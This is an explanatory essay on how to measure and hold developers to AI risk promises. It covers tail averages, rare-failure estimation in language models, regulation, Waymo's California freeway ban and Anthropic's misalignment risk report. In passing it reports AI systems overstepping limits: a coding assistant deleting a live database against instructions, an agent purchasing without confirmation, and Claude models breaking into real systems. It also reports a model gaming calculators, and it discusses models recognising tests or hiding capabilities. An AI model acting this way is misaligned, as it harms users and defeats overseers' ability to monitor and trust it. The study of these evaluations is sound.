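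The tail average is no harder to estimate than the mean when fewer than a fraction α of runs are imperfect, which is common. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that the worst fraction α of runs then includes every imperfect run, plus some perfect ones. If a perfect run has a loss of 0, the tail average is the mean divided by α. For example, if 4% of runs go wrong, the average of the worst 10% is ten times the mean. A 5% error in the mean becomes a 5% error in the tail average, and the two measures rank all such models the same way. The p/α formula for right-or-wrong losses is a special case.

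When imperfect runs are more common than that, an evaluator may still save data by choosing where to collect it. Bourigault and colleagues consider agents that an evaluator can restart from any step. Their method uses a small pilot test to estimate how much the uncertainty at each step affects the tail average, then allocates most of the remaining runs to the steps with the largest effect. On a standard grid-crossing task, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with using the same budget for complete runs.

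The pilot is not always worth the data it uses. In a test where every step mattered equally, the method's error was four to five times that of dividing the budget evenly. A small pilot may also miss a rare disaster, leaving too little of the budget for the step that causes it. Bourigault and colleagues reduce this risk by giving half the weight to how often the agent visits each step. On financial questions, where failures were usually rarer than α, an equally cautious method designed for the mean did better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

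### The worst case

No number of random cases can put an upper limit on the largest possible loss without further assumptions. The model could have a loss much larger than any in a test of n cases, and if that loss occurs with probability 1/(100n), the test would miss it 99% of the time. A test of 100 random cases has a 37% chance of missing model C's loss of 40. The largest observed loss is still useful as an upper limit on a high quantile.

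To put an upper bound on the maximum loss, an evaluator needs a reason to rule out losses above that bound. The evaluator may have checked every possible input, or may know that the loss cannot change by more than a certain amount between similar inputs. A cap on the loss also gives an upper bound, but it is the same for every model.

Searching for failures gives a lower bound on the worst case. If an attacker makes a model produce a loss of 40, its worst case is at least 40, and a longer search can only raise that bound. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a search can mislead. It may find failures so rare that no user will encounter them, or cover the wrong cases and miss failures that users will encounter. A search is a good way to find problems to fix, but it cannot show how often they occur or that none remain.

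### Rare failures in language models

Failures often cluster, which lets evaluators estimate a low failure rate with fewer runs. Kim and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction in one blank was 2/7.

Suppose one kind of question makes up 1% of use, and the system fails on 5% of those questions and none of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a random test of 1,000 questions would probably contain no failures. If instead half the test questions are of that kind, the system will fail on about 25. That kind is 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50. With 25 failures, the estimate is (25/50)/1,000, or 0.05%, which matches the overall rate.

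Kim and colleagues have a program learn which versions of a template a model is likely to fail on and test those more often. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the program needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers left out combinations of models and templates where failures were too rare.

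Failures can also be rare among a model's answers to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word or word fragment at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

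| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each gives one answer. Angell and colleagues report that Llama then looks safer than Qwen at small numbers of samples but less safe after 1,000. The result after 1,000 samples matters most for someone who can keep asking until the model complies. For a person who asks once, what matters is the probability of a harmful answer on a single try, which may be tiny even for a request that produces one within 1,000 samples.

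The judge's errors matter more as the number of answers grows. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would have at least one flagged. A single error rate for every model cannot explain the whole table, because even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were mistakes, the same rate would produce a flagged answer for only about 18% of requests to Llama. Judge errors could still account for much of the rise for the safest models.

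Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Jones and colleagues go a step further and forecast how a model will respond to queries that nobody has tested. They estimate each test query's probability p of producing a given bad output and look at the ten highest values. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest shows roughly what to expect from the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest from the worst in 100. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

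ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b.

Fitting a and b to the ten values and extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

They tested this with requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were very small, so even these misses could be small in absolute terms.

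The direction of an error also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a low estimate can hide a failure, while a high one can cause a false alarm or waste an auditor's time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries, which is an advantage for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

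### When deployment differs from the test

All these methods assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive, or that the evaluator knows how to reweight the test inputs to match. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining a model's failure probability relative to the mix of tasks it is given in practice.

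The measures differ in how much a change in the inputs can affect them. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the cases after release are of a kind missing from the test. The mean can rise by at most 0.01. The 95% quantile can rise no higher than about the 96% quantile of the old cases. The average of the worst 5% can rise by up to 0.2, because the new cases can make up a fifth of that 5%. The worst case and the 99.5% quantile can both rise to 1.

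The way prompts are generated can have a large effect on how often a language model is found to produce very long outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatically generated prompts made models produce at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For one Nemotron model, the rate was 54.5% with one way of generating prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures allow comparisons between models on the same prompts but do not estimate rates in actual use.

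When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. They could still use a sample of 30% of the versions to predict the worst results on unseen ones. But they split the versions at random, so wordings of the same request could appear in both the sample and the unseen versions. This made the test much easier than predicting results for a new kind of request.

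Real conversations are a better guide to future use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

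The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the software tools available to the model. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

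This supports modest extrapolation from one model's users to the next model's users a few months later. Even in that case, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, although they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The support is much weaker for a new group of users, or for attackers who change their requests after seeing the model's replies. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts in either case. A developer can find out how accurate a forecast was only by measuring again after release, which is how Williams and colleagues discovered the 21-fold error.

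## What each measure lets others hold developers to

Suppose OpenAI had promised its customers the rate of calculator hacking that it forecast for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 21 times as high and would have broken the promise, but few customers could have noticed. Someone who reads 1,000 replies has a 98% chance of seeing no cases at the promised rate and a 70% chance at the actual one. Telling the two rates apart takes records from many users. If OpenAI had instead promised that calculator hacking would never happen, the first customer to see a case could have proved the promise false.

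### What counts as a breach

| Promised limit on | What breaks the promise | Who can show it | How to keep it without a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A mean too high to be bad luck | Someone with a fair sample of all cases | Add easy cases |
| Quantile | Too many cases above the stated level | The same, though a count is enough | Let the cases beyond the level get worse |
| Tail average | Too high a mean among the worst cases | Someone with the worst cases and the total number of cases | Pick a convenient α or population |
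| Worst case | One case above the limit | Anyone with a record of that case | Narrow the set of cases covered |
| Worst-group loss | Too high a mean in any group | Someone who also knows who is in each group | Merge a badly served group with a larger one |

A promise about an average can refer to the mean loss over a fixed batch of cases or to the model's expected loss. If a developer promises that the mean loss over next year's 1,000 cases will be at most 1.5, the losses can total no more than 1,500, so a single loss of 2,000 breaks the promise. If the developer instead promises that the model's expected loss is at most 1.5, a mean of 1.6 over the year may be due to bad luck, even if the promise is true. Promises about batches are easier to enforce, but they also make developers liable for bad luck.

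Quantile promises take less information to check, because the checker only has to know whether each loss exceeded the stated level. Suppose a developer promises that at most 5% of cases will exceed a loss of 1. If the true share is exactly 5%, a sample of 100 cases will contain nine or more such losses about 6% of the time, and ten or more about 3% of the time. A checker who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false accusation therefore needs to find at least ten. If the true share is 8%, the checker will find fewer than ten, and so miss the broken promise, 72% of the time. Banks still test their risk models by counting in this way because it is convenient, although they now set capital by a tail average.

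A promise about a tail average can't be checked until the developer states α and the population. Model C's developer can truthfully promise a tail average below 5 if α is 10%, but not if α is 5%, where it is 8.8. Anyone checking the promise also needs to know how many cases went well. A hospital's complaints file may hold its ten largest losses, but these are the worst 10% if the model was used on 100 patients and the worst 1% if it was used on 1,000.

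One failure is enough to refute a worst-case promise. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Either event disproves a claim that the product never does such things, and the user has the records to show it. The developer's best defence is to argue that the promise did not cover the case, so both sides need an exact description of the covered cases beforehand. Test runs without failures cannot prove that the developer has kept the promise.

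A single failure can also be strong evidence against a claim about a rate, if the claimed rate is low enough. Suppose a developer claims at most one disaster in 100,000 runs, and a disaster happens within the first 100. If the claim were true, the chance of this would be at most about 0.1%. But if 1,000 products each had exactly the claimed rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them had a disaster in its first 100 runs. The disaster is therefore much weaker evidence for a critic who picked the product because it failed than for a buyer who was watching it from the start.

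### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act lets developers choose whether to report the mean, a quantile or another measure of accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and requires providers to declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy users can expect, the circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. Under Article 15, the European Commission is also to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed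 postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

A provider can therefore declare a flattering average and omit the tail. The declaration is still useful, because a buyer who measures much lower accuracy on the kind of case the system is meant for can hold the provider to a published number. Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers to report individual serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, however good the declared average is. A report does not by itself show that the provider broke the law, but it gives regulators information that an average would hide.

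New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prescribes a calculation but no pass mark. Employers who use an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor compare its results by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If it scores them, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

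The city's first draft, in 2022, compared the groups' average scores. Commenters objected that unusual score distributions could distort averages, and the city switched to the median. A ratio of averages has another problem: it depends on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary for most scores. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 100 points to every score raises the ratio to 0.93, but doesn't change anyone's rank or the share of each group above the median.

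The median can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, nine of them may be men. An auditor who used the employer's cut-off would find this, but the rule requires a comparison only at the median. An employer breaches this law by using the tool without an audit, or by failing to publish the results or notify candidates. Even a very low ratio is not a breach, though it may be evidence in a discrimination case.

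Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. The first is that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the second is that roads should be safer with them than without them. Crash statistics can test the second aim because it concerns totals. The first aim could mean that the vehicles crash no more often per mile than careful people do, or that they never do anything a careful person would not do. On the stricter reading, a car that drives past a barrier into an area where people are working on the road fails the standard, even if it hits nobody and has an excellent crash rate.

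In aviation and industrial safety, engineers set numerical limits on failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety levels for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. At the highest level, equipment that is rarely needed must have an average probability of dangerous failure below one in 10,000 each time it is needed.

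Both limits are averages, but nobody can verify the aviation target by flying. By the 3/n rule, the test would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent control channels each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. American rules for airliners also require that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which works like a worst-case limit.

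This method is hard to transfer to learned models. Two copies of one model make the same mistakes, so the second adds almost no protection, and two models trained on similar data may share many errors. Even for ordinary software, aviation authorities rely on strict development procedures instead of asking manufacturers to calculate failure probabilities for errors. Those procedures assume that engineers can trace the program's behavior to written requirements, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

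### Waymo's average and California's ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its safety data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The page reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

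The average is unusually easy for outsiders to check. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that a federal order requires, and publishes the data behind its results. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical and complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

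The 82% still depends on several choices:

- **Where the cars drive.** The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates. If Waymo moved cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco, its overall percentage would rise with no change in the software.
- **The kind of crash.** Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by 48%. The latter make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, so they include cases in which someone else hit its car.
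- **The comparison group.** Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This fits Britain's aim of safer roads overall better than its standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover in each city.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Even 271 million miles without one would only rule out rates above about one in 90 million miles.

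Most importantly for the dispute with California, the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo left out freeways because it had driven too few miles on them.

The DMV cited particular events. As the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, with similar incidents on 18 May. The DMV said this happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).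 To return, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo replies that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company also called them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept because Waymo's own recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May to fix the problem and resumed them later in the year. After the November order it paused them again, this time in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

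The two sides use different losses as well as different measures. A car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody has a loss of zero in Waymo's statistics, but it has put the workers at risk. If one such entry in 500 injured someone, a dozen entries would probably injure nobody, and the fault would not show up in the injury rate until there had been many more. Counting the entries gives a regulator an earlier warning. The three cars at Burlingame ran the same company's software, so their errors were probably not independent, and the fault could recur at other closures.

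Defenders of the average can answer that a ban also leads to injuries. If Waymo's surface-street figures held everywhere, each million miles driven by humans instead of Waymo's cars would add about three injury crashes. California did not ban the cars from city streets, where this argument is good, and Waymo has not published the figures needed to make it for freeways. The DMV's case is also incomplete because the reasons it gave the press include no estimate of how often human drivers enter closed work zones. Without one, nobody can say whether the cars are worse than people at avoiding them.

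The DMV imposed the limited ban after a corrective measure had failed. That failure was evidence about Waymo's ability to fix a known fault, and the ban was a reasonable response to it, even if one accepts the 82% figure in full. The order does not follow a pure worst-case rule either, since such a rule would have justified a ban after one entry in May, lasting until Waymo could rule out another.

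California has also adopted rules under which a single event can count as a breach. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* says emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to clear an area. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, and if they do not comply, its permit can be restricted or suspended. The official who sent the request can see whether the cars have left, so enforcement does not depend on the company's statistics.

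### A low risk of something that has not happened

Unlike crashes, catastrophes caused by AI are not common enough to count. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

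A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for a developer's claim that the risk is low. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 20. A year without a catastrophe raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 51%. If the claim is wrong, the record would reveal this only after a catastrophe, when holding the developer responsible could no longer prevent the harm.

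Anthropic's argument combines the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Part of the evidence is that earlier models behaved well and that current ones behave well in tests. The report lists ways this evidence could mislead, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model can tell when it is being tested, even a million test runs without misbehaviour do not set an upper limit on how often it misbehaves outside tests.

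In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Outsiders can test a claim about limited capabilities by giving a model hard tasks, provided that it does not hide what it can do, but the claim may not be true of the next model.

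The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which limited what they could check. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without access to the internal version could not have reached that conclusion.

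Even a developer can overlook rare breaches by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth case only after it began assembling records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious.

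Someone could describe these results as three cases in 141,000 (one in 47,000) or as four in 481 million (one in 120 million). Both are correct, but the second includes vast numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. A promise that the models would never enter a real system without permission doesn't depend on a denominator, and any one of the four cases would break it. Anthropic could still argue that the models had been told they were in a simulation, so the promise would need to state whether it covers mistaken instructions.

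An outside evaluator could more easily test a promise about the search itself. They could hide 59 staged break-ins among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If the search found all 59, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it finds more than 95% of break-ins like the staged ones. The result would not show how often real break-ins occur, or whether the search would find kinds of break-in the evaluator had not thought to stage.
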